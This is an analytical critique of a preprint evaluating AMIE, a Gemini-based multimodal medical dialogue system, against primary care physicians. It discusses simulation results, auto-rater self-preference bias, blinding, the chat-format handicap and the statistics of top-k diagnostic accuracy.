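| Clinical documents | Plain Gemini | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.48 |
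| Clinical documents | AMIE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.17 | 0.04 | 4.57 |
| PTB-XL (ECG) | Plain Gemini | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.60 |
| PTB-XL (ECG) | AMIE | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 4.03 | 0.01 | 3.64 |

AMIE was more accurate on every set of cases and at every list length. On documents, its top-1 accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.98, so the share of wrong first diagnoses fell from 11% to 2%. On ECGs, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.28, a large relative gain, but AMIE's first diagnosis was still wrong in nearly three out of four cases, and the right answer was missing from its first ten in 39%.

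The scores for information gathering barely changed, which is odd for a framework designed to ask better questions. Plain Gemini scored 3.99 or 4.00 on all four sets, so the auto-rater was probably giving almost every conversation a 4, which would make improvement hard to detect. The diagnostic gains may come from better questions that the auto-rater did not score higher, or from the repeated revision of the differential. The experiment removed the whole framework at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. Nagda and colleagues did test individual components of the later video system.

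Hallucination, by contrast, was more common with the framework. The rate rose from 0.00 to 0.04 on documents, or about one consultation in 25, and from 0.00 to 0.01 on ECGs. Saab and colleagues call the rates negligible, while acknowledging that they are sometimes higher with the framework. One in 25 does not seem negligible for a medical system, although the auto-rater's definition also covers harmless memory errors. The framework's running summary of the case may be a cause, since later replies can repeat any mistake in it. The table gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how precise the 0.04 is.

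The comparison may also overstate the framework's advantage. The developers built the simulation to try out changes quickly, and a system improved using a test tends to do well on that test. They do not report putting similar effort into plain Gemini's prompt. The framework also calls Gemini several times for each reply, and the extra computation alone might improve the diagnosis. A stronger test would give plain Gemini a carefully developed prompt and as much computation as the framework uses.

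### Images alone and images with dialogue

Another experiment tested how much the conversation adds to the image. Gemini diagnosed some cases from the image alone, while AMIE had the same kind of image and also interviewed the patient. Accuracy was higher with dialogue on all four sets of cases, and the difference in top-1 accuracy was significant for the lesions in PAD-UFES-20.

A doctor would expect this, since the same red patch can mean different things depending on how long it has been there and whether it itches. But only the system with dialogue had the state-aware framework, so the framework may account for some of the gain.

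Saab and colleagues go further and say that AMIE combines the dialogue and the image by checking each against the other. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not test AMIE with the dialogue alone. If AMIE did nearly as well without the image, the image would be adding little. This is a particular concern for the ECG cases, because Gemini had made up their symptoms to fit the diagnosis.

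### Changing the patient

Real patients with the same disease differ in how they talk and what they mention. The developers used a language model to alter the scenarios in three ways, without changing the essential medical facts:

- They gave the simulated patient a random mix of high and low scores on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some patients became more talkative, for example, and others more anxious or less agreeable.
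- They changed demographic details such as sex, gender and race.
- They reworded symptoms, shifted the description of the timeline or added minor details about the patient's family or social life.

For the last two, another language model filtered out changes that did not fit the disease. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy, information gathering, management plans and hallucination rate all stayed close to their original levels, with no significant drops.

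The result is encouraging evidence that AMIE does not depend on one way of phrasing a complaint. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the developers changed the patient's race in the written scenario and do not mention changing the photograph to match. If the photograph stayed the same, the test shows how AMIE responds to a word in the patient's description, not how well it recognises a rash on darker skin. SCIN includes a wide range of skin tones, so the developers could have directly compared AMIE's accuracy across skin tones.

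They also did not report varying how well patients could read and write, a known weak point of the text-only AMIE. The personality test has a similar gap, because the patients with altered personalities presumably still had instructions to tell the truth. A patient who hides how much they drink or contradicts an earlier answer would be a harder test than one who is only anxious.

### Further training on medical data

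The text-only AMIE had been a specially trained model, so the developers also tested whether extra training would help the new one. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the doctor's next message in simulated consultations, and also trained it on skin images from SCIN and questions from ECG-QA and ClinicalDoc-QA. They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on simulated consultations set aside for testing.

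Fine-tuning significantly improved top-3 accuracy on ECGs but not on skin images or documents. This is probably because ECG-QA offers more than 159,000 training examples with answers based on cardiologists' work. Gemini generated the simulated consultations itself, so they could add little to its medical knowledge. Some of the ECG gain may be due to familiarity, since ECG-QA draws on the same collection of recordings as the test cases.

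The effect of fine-tuning on management plans is unclear because the preprint contradicts itself. According to the text, plans became less appropriate for both skin and ECG cases, but the caption of the accompanying figure states that fine-tuning notably improved ECG plans and brought modest gains on SCIN. The discussion section also refers to worse management plans, and the developers decided against fine-tuning. Both facts fit the text better than the caption, but they don't settle which is correct.

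Saab and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small and that training on it weakened the model's general language skills and its ability to follow instructions. They kept the original Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also made it easier to switch to newer models later.

That was a reasonable choice for the conversation, but it did not solve the ECG problem. Specialised training can help with ECGs. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes PULSE, a model fine-tuned on more than a million synthetic ECG images, which outperformed general multimodal models at reading ECGs. AMIE could perhaps get this benefit without the drawbacks by sending each ECG to a specialised model and leaving the conversation to Gemini. *CardioBench* similarly recommends combining language models with validated image-reading components and measurement tools.

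### A newer base model

The easiest upgrade was to replace the base model. The early test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Saab and Freyberg's announcement used the same simulation:

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top-3 accuracy | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Management plan | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Information gathering | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Consultations without hallucination | 0.99 | 0.99 |

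The gains in accuracy and management plans were statistically significant. All scores here have a maximum of 1. They are useful for comparing the two models but do not match the preprint's results for individual sets of cases. AMIE's four top-3 scores in the preprint average 0.72, compared with 0.59 in the announcement, so the announcement must have used a different mix or weighting of cases.

The score for information gathering did not change, which again suggests that the auto-rater could not distinguish good interviews from slightly better ones. The improvement in management plans is easier to believe because it is larger than any difference the framework made to management plan scores.

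### Gemini as writer, doctor and judge

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the scenarios, was the model underlying AMIE, and graded the consultations. Saab and colleagues do not name the model that played the patient, but it was presumably Gemini too. This overlap could distort the results, because Gemini might grade consultations that sound like its own more highly and might write cases that are easy for it to solve.

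There is good evidence for the first of these. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, including Gemini 3.7 Flash (by 1.24 positions) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (by 0.68). Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the effect, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly.

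The preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the same models interviewed simulated patients in 200 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own full-length consultations 0.63 points higher than the other judges did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own 0.25 points higher. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians, so their results show only how far the AI judges differ from each other. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge answers about images, and it was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

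AMIE and the plain system both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a bias of this size should raise both scores and largely cancel out when the two are compared. The framework changed the management score by only 0.04 to 0.29 points, which is less than the extra points Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own work. The absolute scores are probably too high, but the differences between the two systems are more reliable. The bias would be a serious problem if the auto-rater had compared Gemini with another company's model or with physicians' conversations.

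The cancellation may not be complete. Ansari and colleagues also found that AI judges favour longer answers, so a framework that makes AMIE wordier could raise its scores without improving the consultation. Diagnostic accuracy is less vulnerable, because the auto-rater only checks whether a condition on the list matches the correct one. If the auto-rater was still Gemini 2.0 Flash when the newer base model was tested, self-preference may have favoured the older version, yet the newer one scored higher.

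Using Gemini to write the cases is harder to correct for. If Gemini wrongly associates a heart rhythm disorder with a certain symptom, it could write that symptom into the scenario, recognise it during the consultation and be marked correct, although a real patient with the disorder would not have the symptom. The ECG cases are most exposed to this, since Gemini supplied almost everything except the ECG, age and sex. AMIE's low accuracy on them suggests that the invented histories did not reveal much about the diagnosis. The skin cases used details from real people, and the document cases came from clinical partners. The framework improved accuracy on those cases too, so its advantage does not depend on histories invented by Gemini.

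The check against specialists shows that the auto-rater can rank text-only consultations roughly as a specialist would on three criteria. It does not show that the auto-rater can judge how AMIE handled an image, or that the simulated patients were realistic. It also could not have revealed a preference by Gemini for its own output, because the consultations came from physicians and a version of AMIE that ran on PaLM 2.

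Specialists could have rated a sample of the simulated consultations, and a model from another company could have scored the rest. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families. The study could also have tested the framework itself by having the human actors consult plain Gemini as well as AMIE and the physicians, but it did not include such a group.

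## How the comparison with physicians was designed

Each of the 105 scenarios went through the same steps. Saab and colleagues print both consultations for three of them, so readers can follow a patient from start to finish.

### One patient, two consultations

One of the three is the 31-year-old woman with the bumps on her forearm. Her scenario lists molluscum contagiosum as the correct diagnosis, and a viral rash and the Koebner phenomenon, in which a skin disease appears along a line of injury, as plausible alternatives.

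The actor consulted AMIE and a PCP in random order. Actors get used to a script and may give a smoother account the second time, so random order spreads that advantage across both sides. Before the chat, the PCP saw only the patient's name, age and sex. The actor had the scenario on screen throughout and shared images by pasting a link.

The physician asked for a photo at once, followed up with short questions and suggested molluscum in the eighth of 11 messages. AMIE sent 22 messages, asking for a photo in the third and naming molluscum in the twelfth.

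After each chat, the actor filled in a questionnaire about the doctor, and AMIE and the physician each wrote a report listing possible conditions. In one case, both put molluscum first, but the physician listed only the minimum of three conditions, while AMIE listed ten.

Three specialists then independently rated each consultation. Dermatologists rated the skin scenarios, cardiologists the ECGs and internists (specialists in internal medicine) the clinical documents. They saw the scenario and transcript, with links to the images, on one half of the screen and answered questions on the other. Each specialist rated both AMIE's and the physician's consultation for a scenario, so a strict rater would lower the scores of both. The 210 consultations required 630 sets of ratings, an average of 35 per specialist.

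The specialists knew the correct diagnosis when they gave their ratings. This helps raters notice a missed clue, but it can also make a lucky guess look like good reasoning.

### The participants

Ten of the 19 PCPs worked in India and nine in Canada, and all were board-certified. Their median experience since finishing residency was 6 years, and the middle half had between 3.5 and 11.5 years. The 18 specialists who rated them came from India and North America. They had slightly less experience, with a median of 5 years and the middle half between 4 and 8, though in narrower fields.

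The preprint's abstract lists 25 actors, but its methods section lists 20, ten in each country. Saab and colleagues do not explain the difference, which matters little for the results. Each actor played an average of about five scenarios if there were 20 actors, or about four if there were 25.

More importantly, the preprint does not explain how the researchers found the physicians. It also does not mention whether the physicians practised with the chat tool first, as those in the text-only study did.

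### Building the scenarios

The researchers divided the scenarios equally among the three types of artifact:

| Artifact | Scenarios | Source of the artifact | Who wrote the patient's story |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 35 | SCIN, the public collection of skin images | Dermatologists |
| ECGs | 35 | PTB-XL, the public collection of ECG recordings | Cardiologists |
| Clinical documents | 35 | Invented for the study | Internists |

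The researchers wanted the skin cases to cover dangerous conditions as well as common ones, so they deliberately included 11 conditions, among them melanoma, psoriasis and eczema, and chose others by how often they appear in SCIN. For each condition, they picked a skin type at random to get a mix of patients, then took the case on which the image labellers were least confident. The preprint refers to "the remaining 39 conditions", which would make 50 conditions, but there were only 35 scenarios. The researchers may have drawn the scenarios from a pool of 50.

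The researchers divided the ECGs into six groups: heart attacks, conduction problems, enlarged heart chambers, rhythm disorders, changes in the trace after each heartbeat's main spike, and normal recordings. Within each group, they chose recordings that an earlier computer model had classified with the least certainty, while covering both sexes and a range of ages. Recordings that are hard for a computer model to classify are not necessarily hard for a cardiologist, so the ECGs may not be difficult in the same way as the skin photos.

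The internists wrote fictitious blood, urine and stool results and letters from earlier consultations. They concentrated on conditions common in primary care. The documents had to contain the important clues without stating the diagnosis or treatment.

To imitate the poor pictures that patients often send, the researchers displayed half of the ECGs and half of the documents on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a smartphone. The skin images did not need this step because members of the public had taken them with their own phones.

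Choosing uncertain images makes the test harder, but it also makes the answer key less reliable. If the people labelling a photo hesitated between two diseases, it may show the one they ranked second. The dermatologists and cardiologists partly solved this by writing a history that pointed to the chosen diagnosis, so each case combines a real rash or heartbeat with an invented history. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that this history may not match the real patient's. Invented histories are also likely to be tidier than real ones, which could help any doctor who knows the textbook description, and perhaps a language model most of all.

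The researchers wanted each case to require both the artifact and the history for a confident diagnosis. The printed examples only partly meet this standard. The physician who saw the woman with the bumps suggested molluscum because she had described them as skin-coloured with a small dent in the middle, but wanted a closer look before being certain. AMIE ranked hypothyroidism first for the woman with fatigue before it discussed her blood results, which would have suggested the diagnosis almost by themselves. Three scenarios are too few to show how many of the 105 fell short of the standard.

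Saab and colleagues also included some normal cases but do not say how many. A patient with a normal artifact may still be ill, as with the man with costochondritis, whose ECG AMIE called normal. The number of healthy patients would therefore be useful to know. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the text-only study, an anonymous referee estimated that ruling out disease makes up well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care. The referee worried that a system tested mostly on sick patients could convince healthy people that something was seriously wrong with them.

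### Differences between the two performances

The main argument for using the same actor twice is that both doctors meet the same patient, but in the printed chest pain scenario the patient was not quite the same for both.

With AMIE, the actor rated the pain at 8 out of 10 and said he was not short of breath. In his second message, he volunteered that pressing between the ribs and the breastbone made the pain worse. With the physician, he rated the pain at 6, reported some difficulty breathing and a little sweating, and never mentioned that pressing caused pain.

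These differences affect the diagnosis. Pain on pressure is the typical sign of costochondritis, the correct diagnosis, while breathlessness and sweating are warning signs of a heart attack. The physician suspected a heart attack, told the patient to go to the emergency department and ranked costochondritis fourth, while AMIE ranked it first. AMIE had an easier patient, but the physician was also partly responsible for the error, because they never asked whether pressing on the chest hurt and reported enlarged T waves on the ECG, which AMIE considered normal.

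Differences of this kind should mostly cancel out over 105 scenarios if they are random, but not if actors tended to respond differently to the two styles of questioning. AMIE usually asked two things at a time, while the physician in this case put around ten questions in one message and asked the patient to answer whichever applied. Getting a fuller story by asking better questions is a skill that deserves credit, but it does not explain why the patient was breathless in one chat and not in the other.

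The researchers could have checked for this by comparing every transcript with its script and counting the departures, but the preprint reports no such check. It prints only six of the 210 consultations in full, so outsiders cannot do the count themselves. Publishing the rest would raise few privacy concerns because the patients were fictional.

### The questions about artifacts

For the study, the researchers wrote a new 11-question rubric called Multimodal Understanding and Handling (MUH). Specialists answered the first nine questions, and patient actors answered the last two.

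| Item | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact quality | Is the artifact good enough to support a clinical decision? | Five points, from definitely not to definitely |
| Engagement | Did the doctor acknowledge and refer to the artifact? | Yes or no |
| Need for more artifacts | Would a reasonable clinician have asked for more, such as a photo from another angle? | Yes or no |
| Requests for more artifacts | If so, how completely did the doctor ask for them? | Five points |
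| Interpretation | How accurately did the doctor identify the clinically relevant findings? | Five points, from none or all wrong to all correct |
| Hallucination in the report | Did the written report describe something that is not in the artifact? | No; yes, but clinically insignificant; yes, and significant |
| Hallucination in the consultation | Did the doctor do so during the chat? | Same as above |
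| Artifact-grounded reasoning | Did the doctor use the artifact appropriately to guide the conversation and support the reasoning? | Yes or no |
| Accuracy of answers | How accurately did the doctor answer the patient's questions about the artifact? | Five points, from very poor to excellent |
| Intent of questions (actor) | How well did the doctor address what the patient wanted to know about the artifact? | Five points, up to very helpful |
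| Explanation (actor) | How clearly did the doctor explain the findings? | Five points, from very poor to excellent |

Two of the items, on artifact quality and the need for more artifacts, describe the case rather than the doctor. Excluding them leaves nine, which are presumably the "9 axes" in the study's headline result. If so, actors gave two of those nine scores, although the abstract attributes the result to the specialists.

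Several items measure separate skills that a single score would combine. For example, a doctor might read an ECG correctly and then ignore it, or reason sensibly from a finding that is not there. The two hallucination items also distinguish mistakes the patient heard from those that appeared only in the report.

The engagement item favors AMIE because it rewards describing artifacts to the patient. In the molluscum case, the physician asked for a photo and never commented on it. Saab and colleagues accept that the physician used the photo to reason about the case, but argue that a patient who gets no comment cannot know whether the photo arrived or whether the doctor looked at the right spot. That is a fair point about communication, but the same team had built AMIE to describe each artifact in detail as soon as it arrived, while the physicians may not have known that such descriptions counted.

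The preprint does not report how often the specialists agreed with each other on the new questions, so it is hard to know how much a score depends on who gave it. Collecting three opinions per consultation reduces this dependence but does not show how large it is.

### The established questionnaires

The remaining questions came mostly from the text-only study, which had adapted them from three sources:

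- the General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire, on which patients in the UK rate matters such as a doctor's politeness and listening
- the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), a practical exam of the UK's Royal College of Physicians
- Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice, a set of criteria taken from a published review of how doctors should talk with patients.

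The specialists also answered questions about diagnosis and management from Tu and colleagues' earlier study, such as whether the plan was appropriate. Reusing these questions makes the two studies easier to compare, and it kept the team from tailoring the questions to the new system.

The anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* said that using specialists to judge generalists introduced significant bias. Specialists see a small, selected group of patients who are much more likely to be ill, so they may undervalue a decision to wait and see. Generalists also tend to be better at patient-centred communication and have more practice at rating it in trainees. The referee also doubted that actors could stand in for real patients in deciding what matters to a patient.

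The multimodal study kept specialists as raters. This was the right choice for the questions about artifacts, because a dermatologist can judge much better than a generalist whether a doctor described a mole correctly. The objection to specialist raters is stronger for empathy, history-taking and the decision to refer. The study could have used both, with specialists rating the handling of artifacts and experienced primary care physicians rating everything else.

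### The statistical model

Most ratings lie on an ordered scale. "Good" is better than "fair", but nobody can say by how much, so averaging the numbers can mislead. Saab and colleagues used a cumulative logistic model, which avoids the problem by modelling the chance that a rating reaches each level. For a consultation in scenario s and a level c on the scale, the model can be written as:

```
ln[ P(Y ≥ c) / P(Y < c) ] = β·A + u_s − θ_c
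```

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rating Y is c or higher. On the right:

- A is 1 if the doctor was AMIE and 0 if it was a PCP.
- β is the effect of having AMIE as the doctor. A positive value means higher ratings for AMIE.
- θ_c is the threshold for level c. It is higher for "excellent" than for "good".
- u_s is an adjustment for scenario s, positive if both doctors tend to score well on it and negative if both tend to score badly.

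Statisticians call β a fixed effect because the model estimates one value for the whole study. They call u_s a random intercept because the model treats the 105 scenarios as a sample from a larger population, usually assuming that the intercepts follow a normal distribution.

If β is 1 and physicians have a 50% chance of being rated at least "good" on an average scenario, AMIE's chance would be 73%. On an easier scenario with u_s = 1, the physicians' chance would be 73% and AMIE's 88%. The gap in percentage points changes, but AMIE's odds are 2.7 times the physicians' in both cases.

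For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used the same model with a single threshold. For diagnostic accuracy, the outcome was whether the correct condition appeared among the first k on the list, and they added a term for k that can move in only one direction. This makes sense because looking further down the list cannot lower the chance of finding the correct condition.

To summarise preferences, the researchers compared each specialist's ratings of the two consultations and took a majority vote of the three. A scenario counted as a tie if at least two specialists rated both consultations the same, or if opinions were evenly divided. The researchers then applied a one-sided chi-squared test to the wins. A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction and reaches significance more easily than a two-sided test. For the breakdown by artifact type, they used McNemar's test, a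 test for paired yes-or-no answers, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

The preprint also describes AMIE as "non-inferior" on measures where it was not clearly better. To show non-inferiority in a clinical trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new treatment may be, then show that any shortfall is smaller than this margin. Saab and colleagues give no margin. A non-significant difference may be close to zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it.

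### What 19 physicians can represent

The 19 physicians conducted 105 consultations, an average of about 5.5 each. The statistical model adjusts for differences in scenario difficulty, but Saab and colleagues mention no similar adjustment for differences in skill between physicians.

The omission matters because consultations by the same physician are not independent. A doctor who types slowly or rarely reads ECGs will probably do badly in several chats for the same reason. Five poor consultations by one doctor are therefore weaker evidence about physicians in general than five by different doctors.

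A standard formula estimates the effect of having each physician conduct several consultations. If each physician conducts m consultations, and the scores of two consultations by the same physician have correlation ρ, then n consultations carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The preprint gives no value for ρ. If it were 0.1, the 105 physician consultations would carry as much information as about 72 independent ones. If it were 0.2, that number would fall to about 55, and the margin of error around the physicians' average would be nearly 40% wider than if all 105 were independent. If it were 1, the number would be 19, the same as the number of physicians.

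The model could have included this variation with one more term:

```
ln[ P(Y ≥ c) / P(Y < c) ] = β·A + u_s + (1 − A)·v_d − θ_c
```

Here v_d is the adjustment for physician d. It disappears when A is 1, because AMIE is the same system in every consultation.

Leaving out v_d makes the results look more certain than they are as evidence about physicians in general, though it does not by itself tilt the comparison towards AMIE. The calculations apply best to these 19 doctors facing new scenarios of the same kind. Large differences with p-values below 0.001 would probably remain significant if v_d were included, but those just under 0.05 might not. A breakdown by physician would show whether most of the 19 did worse than AMIE or a few weak performers pulled the average down.

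The specialists' ratings raise a similar problem, because three ratings of one chat don't provide as much information as ratings of three separate chats. The scenario adjustment accounts for what AMIE's and the physician's consultations have in common, but not for what made one of them unusually good or bad. If the researchers entered the three ratings separately, the model's estimates would look even more precise than they are. Tu and colleagues avoided this in the text-only study by taking the median of the three. The multimodal preprint does not state whether the researchers combined the ratings before fitting the model.

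The study's ten doctors in India and nine in Canada were too few to represent primary care in either country, let alone elsewhere, and better statistics would not fix that. Recruiting more physicians, with fewer consultations each, would have improved the study more than adding scenarios.

### Could the raters tell which doctor was the AI?

The abstract describes the study as double-blind, which here means that neither the actors nor the specialists knew which doctor was AMIE. The blinding cannot have worked every time. In one printed transcript, the woman with the bumps asked for a referral, and AMIE replied that "as an AI" it could not provide referrals or order tests. The actor read this before rating the consultation, and the specialists had it in the transcript.

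Even without such a slip, there were strong hints about which doctor was human. AMIE told the woman with fatigue that it could not prescribe medication, while the physician in the same scenario offered to fax a prescription to her pharmacy. The physician in the chest pain case told the patient to take two drugs, identified by brand name, and to come to the emergency department for another ECG.

The writing styles differed just as clearly. AMIE opened nearly every message by thanking or reassuring the patient, wrote in complete sentences and often used bulleted lists. Two of the three physicians wrote in fragments or with careless capitalisation, and one misspelled "thyroiditis". Raters also saw enough chats that they could learn these differences. Actors had about four or five pairs of chats each, and specialists rated an average of 17 or 18 pairs each. Every pair included one consultation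 by AMIE.

Saab and colleagues concede that differences in style could have revealed who was writing and that this is hard to control fully. It is unclear how much this affected the scores, or in which direction. A rater who distrusts AI might mark AMIE down, while one who is impressed by it might mark it up. The effect should be smallest for diagnostic accuracy, which depends on whether the right condition is on a list, and largest for impressions such as empathy or trust.

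The researchers could have tested the blinding by asking the raters to guess whether each consultation was with AMIE or a physician. The MIT computer scientist Peter Szolovits, the other referee in the *Peer Review File*, suggested after reading a revised version of the text-only study that it had missed an opportunity to ask the actors this. The multimodal preprint doesn't report asking it either. Guesses close to chance would have indicated that the blinding was sound, and if most had been correct, the researchers could have checked whether the ratings were correlated with the guesses.

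The researchers could have removed the most obvious clues to which consultations were AMIE's. They could have told AMIE not to mention being an AI and given it the same fictional power to prescribe and refer as the physicians. An editor could also have rewritten all the transcripts in one neutral style for the specialists, although this would have removed some of the communication they were supposed to rate.

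### The handicap of typing

Live typing had already put the physicians in the text-only study at a disadvantage, and Tu and colleagues warned against taking their results as representative of ordinary practice. In his review of that study, Szolovits doubted that patients would find it natural to take turns typing with either a human or an AI. Remote consultations usually involve speech and often video, which lets a patient show a rash or how far a joint moves.

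The multimodal study answers part of this objection, since patients could now send a picture of the rash. Saab and colleagues also defend the chat format as realistic because doctors and patients already use messaging apps widely. They add that NHS England has issued guidance allowing their use in certain circumstances, such as during the pandemic.

This defence is stronger for sharing artifacts than for the consultation as a whole. According to the preprint, the messaging apps support asynchronous communication, in which a patient sends a photo or a lab result and the doctor replies when free. But physicians in the study had to take a full history, explain a diagnosis and agree on a plan by typing live. Saab and colleagues note that video calls are more common in telemedicine and caution that the chat format may have hindered the clinicians.

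In the transcripts, three physicians tried to do things they would do routinely in a clinic. The physician treating the woman with fatigue asked her for the results of a physical examination, including her thyroid and reflexes, and she answered that she did not know. The physician in the chest pain case asked twice for the patient's blood pressure and did not get it. The one who saw the bumps wanted a better look at them. AMIE could not examine patients either, but it did not have the physicians' examination skills to begin with.

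The anonymous referee pointed out that clinicians are conditioned to keep consultations short, which may also have worked against the physicians. A physician who is fairly sure of the diagnosis after eight questions will tend to stop, while AMIE can write a long, reassuring paragraph in seconds and has no other patients waiting. Patients would benefit from some of this advantage in real use, but some of it reflects a habit that serves doctors well in a busy clinic and lowers their marks in this exam.

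The comparison is fair for someone who can reach a doctor or an AI only through a messaging app. It is less useful for someone choosing between AMIE and a clinic appointment, because the chat format put the physicians at a disadvantage. The study cannot show whether AMIE would still lead if the physicians saw patients in person, or by how much.

A later study of how AMIE manages disease also used actors and text chat. In an independent comment, Xing (2026), an assistant professor at the University of Sheffield's School of Mathematical and Physical Sciences, called that study methodologically careful and approved of its randomisation, blinding and corrections for multiple comparisons. But he stressed that consulting scripted patients only by text is quite different from how doctors actually work. He also suspected that AMIE's advantage might come more from the rapid progress of general AI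 models than from the system built around them, because general-purpose models had scored similarly on one of the study's benchmarks.

The comparison with physicians cannot show how much the framework contributed, since no actor consulted Gemini without it. It also cannot separate the physicians' medical ability from their ability to show it in a chat window. Adding a third group, in which physicians saw the same actors over video, would have allowed a direct estimate of how much the chat format handicapped them. Google's researchers later tested physicians over video, but with a different version of AMIE and different scenarios.

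## Diagnostic accuracy

Saab and colleagues computed top-k accuracy from the lists that AMIE and the physicians submitted after each consultation. If r is the position of the correct condition on a list, then:

```
top-k accuracy = (number of lists with r ≤ k) / (total number of lists)
```

The three scenarios with printed transcripts can serve as a small example:

| Patient | Correct condition | Position on AMIE's list | Position on the physician's list |
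|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with bumps on her forearm | Molluscum contagiosum | 1st of 10 | 1st of 3 |
| Woman with fatigue | Hypothyroidism | 1st of 10 | 1st of 3 |
| Man with chest pain | Costochondritis | 1st of 10 | 4th of 5 |

The physicians' top-1 accuracy in these three cases is two out of three, or 67%. Their top-3 accuracy is also 67%, because costochondritis, the correct diagnosis for the man with chest pain, is fourth on the list. Their top-4 accuracy is 100%. AMIE's accuracy is 100% at every k, but only because Saab and colleagues picked cases that AMIE had got right.

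An automated rater judged whether each condition on a list matched the correct diagnosis. Most matches are easy to judge, as when one physician wrote "primary hypothyroidism" for "hypothyroidism" and another misspelled costochondritis. Near misses, such as a milder form of the right disease, are harder. In the text-only study, Tu and colleagues had three specialists decide each match by majority vote. They also repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of a match, and AMIE stayed ahead of the physicians. The multimodal preprint does not report similar checks on its lists.

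Top-k accuracy penalizes all wrong answers equally, however harmful they are. The physician's wrong answer for the man with chest pain led to an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, but mistaking a heart attack for sore cartilage would lower top-1 accuracy by the same amount.

### AMIE's lead over the physicians

AMIE was more accurate than the physicians at every k from 1 to 10, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The p-value does not measure the size of the difference, and Saab and colleagues plot the two accuracy curves without giving percentages in the text.

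The statistical model has a single term for AMIE's advantage across all values of k, so it compares the two accuracy curves as a whole. The preprint gives no separate test for top-1 accuracy, the measure that matters most to a patient about to act on one diagnosis. Tu and colleagues tested each k separately in the text-only study.

The model's description suggests that it used every list ten times, once for each k. If so, the physician's list for the man with chest pain would count as three wrong answers and seven right ones, although it is one list with the correct condition in one place. Treating these as ten separate pieces of evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. In the extreme case, where every list is either right at every k or wrong at every k, a reported p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.3. The actual overstatement must be smaller, since some lists change from wrong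 to right as k grows, and the study's p-value may be far below 0.001. Separate paired tests at k = 1 and k = 3 would have avoided this problem.

Even so, AMIE's lead is probably real. It agrees with the text-only study, and Nagda and colleagues later found that AMIE had higher top-1 accuracy than physicians who consulted by video (91% vs. 77%, p = 0.039). The difference in top-3 accuracy was not significant (98% vs. 90%, p = 0.179). The physicians ranked the right condition second or third in about 13% of cases, so the size of AMIE's lead depends on how many diagnoses are counted.

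### The length of the lists

As in the text-only study, AMIE's longer lists of diagnoses may explain part of its lead in top-k accuracy at high values of k. In two of the three printed cases, AMIE listed ten conditions and the physician listed three.

Suppose two doctors are equally good and would rank every possible condition in the same order. The correct one comes first in 50% of cases, second or third in another 20%, fourth or fifth in 6%, and sixth to tenth in 8%. One doctor always writes down ten conditions and the other only three:

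| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writes ten conditions | 50% | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Writes three conditions | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the hypothetical comparison, the doctor with the longer lists scores 14 points higher at k = 10 despite being no better at diagnosis, but the two doctors score the same up to k = 3. In the real study, everyone had to list at least three conditions, so differences in list length cannot explain AMIE's lead at k = 1, 2 or 3.

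Saab and Freyberg describe AMIE's lists as both more accurate and more complete than the physicians', but completeness depends partly on how many conditions are listed. Saab and colleagues mention that neither AMIE nor the physicians always listed ten conditions, but they do not give the average length for either, so it is unknown how much list length contributes to the difference in accuracy at higher k.

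A short list can be a sign of confidence, though the physicians could also have listed ten conditions and arguably lost marks by listing fewer. The physician who saw the woman with fatigue listed primary, subclinical and central hypothyroidism, which are three versions of one disease. This doctor had evidently settled on the thyroid and was filling in the minimum number of conditions. AMIE also ranked hypothyroidism first, but went on to list sleep apnoea, perimenopause and two adrenal disorders.

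Adding an implausible condition in ninth place does not lower accuracy, but in a clinic it could lead to an unnecessary test or worry a patient. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy therefore better show who was the stronger diagnostician, while top-10 accuracy is more useful for judging whether a list would remind a doctor of something they had overlooked.

### Results for each type of artifact

Both AMIE and the physicians were more accurate on scenarios with clinical documents than on those with ECGs or skin photographs (p < 0.001). AMIE's lead over the physicians was statistically significant for the documents but not for the ECGs or skin photographs taken separately. Saab and colleagues suggest that the smaller samples may be the reason.

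The samples were certainly small. Each type of artifact had 35 scenarios, and the usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 50% is then:

```
1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 35) ≈ 0.17
```

A doctor who got half of the ECG cases right could have a true accuracy from about 33% to 67% on cases of this kind. With all 105 scenarios, the margin of error shrinks to about 10 points. It also shrinks when accuracy is high, and at 90% it would be about 10 points even with 35 cases. This may have made it easier to detect a difference on the document cases.

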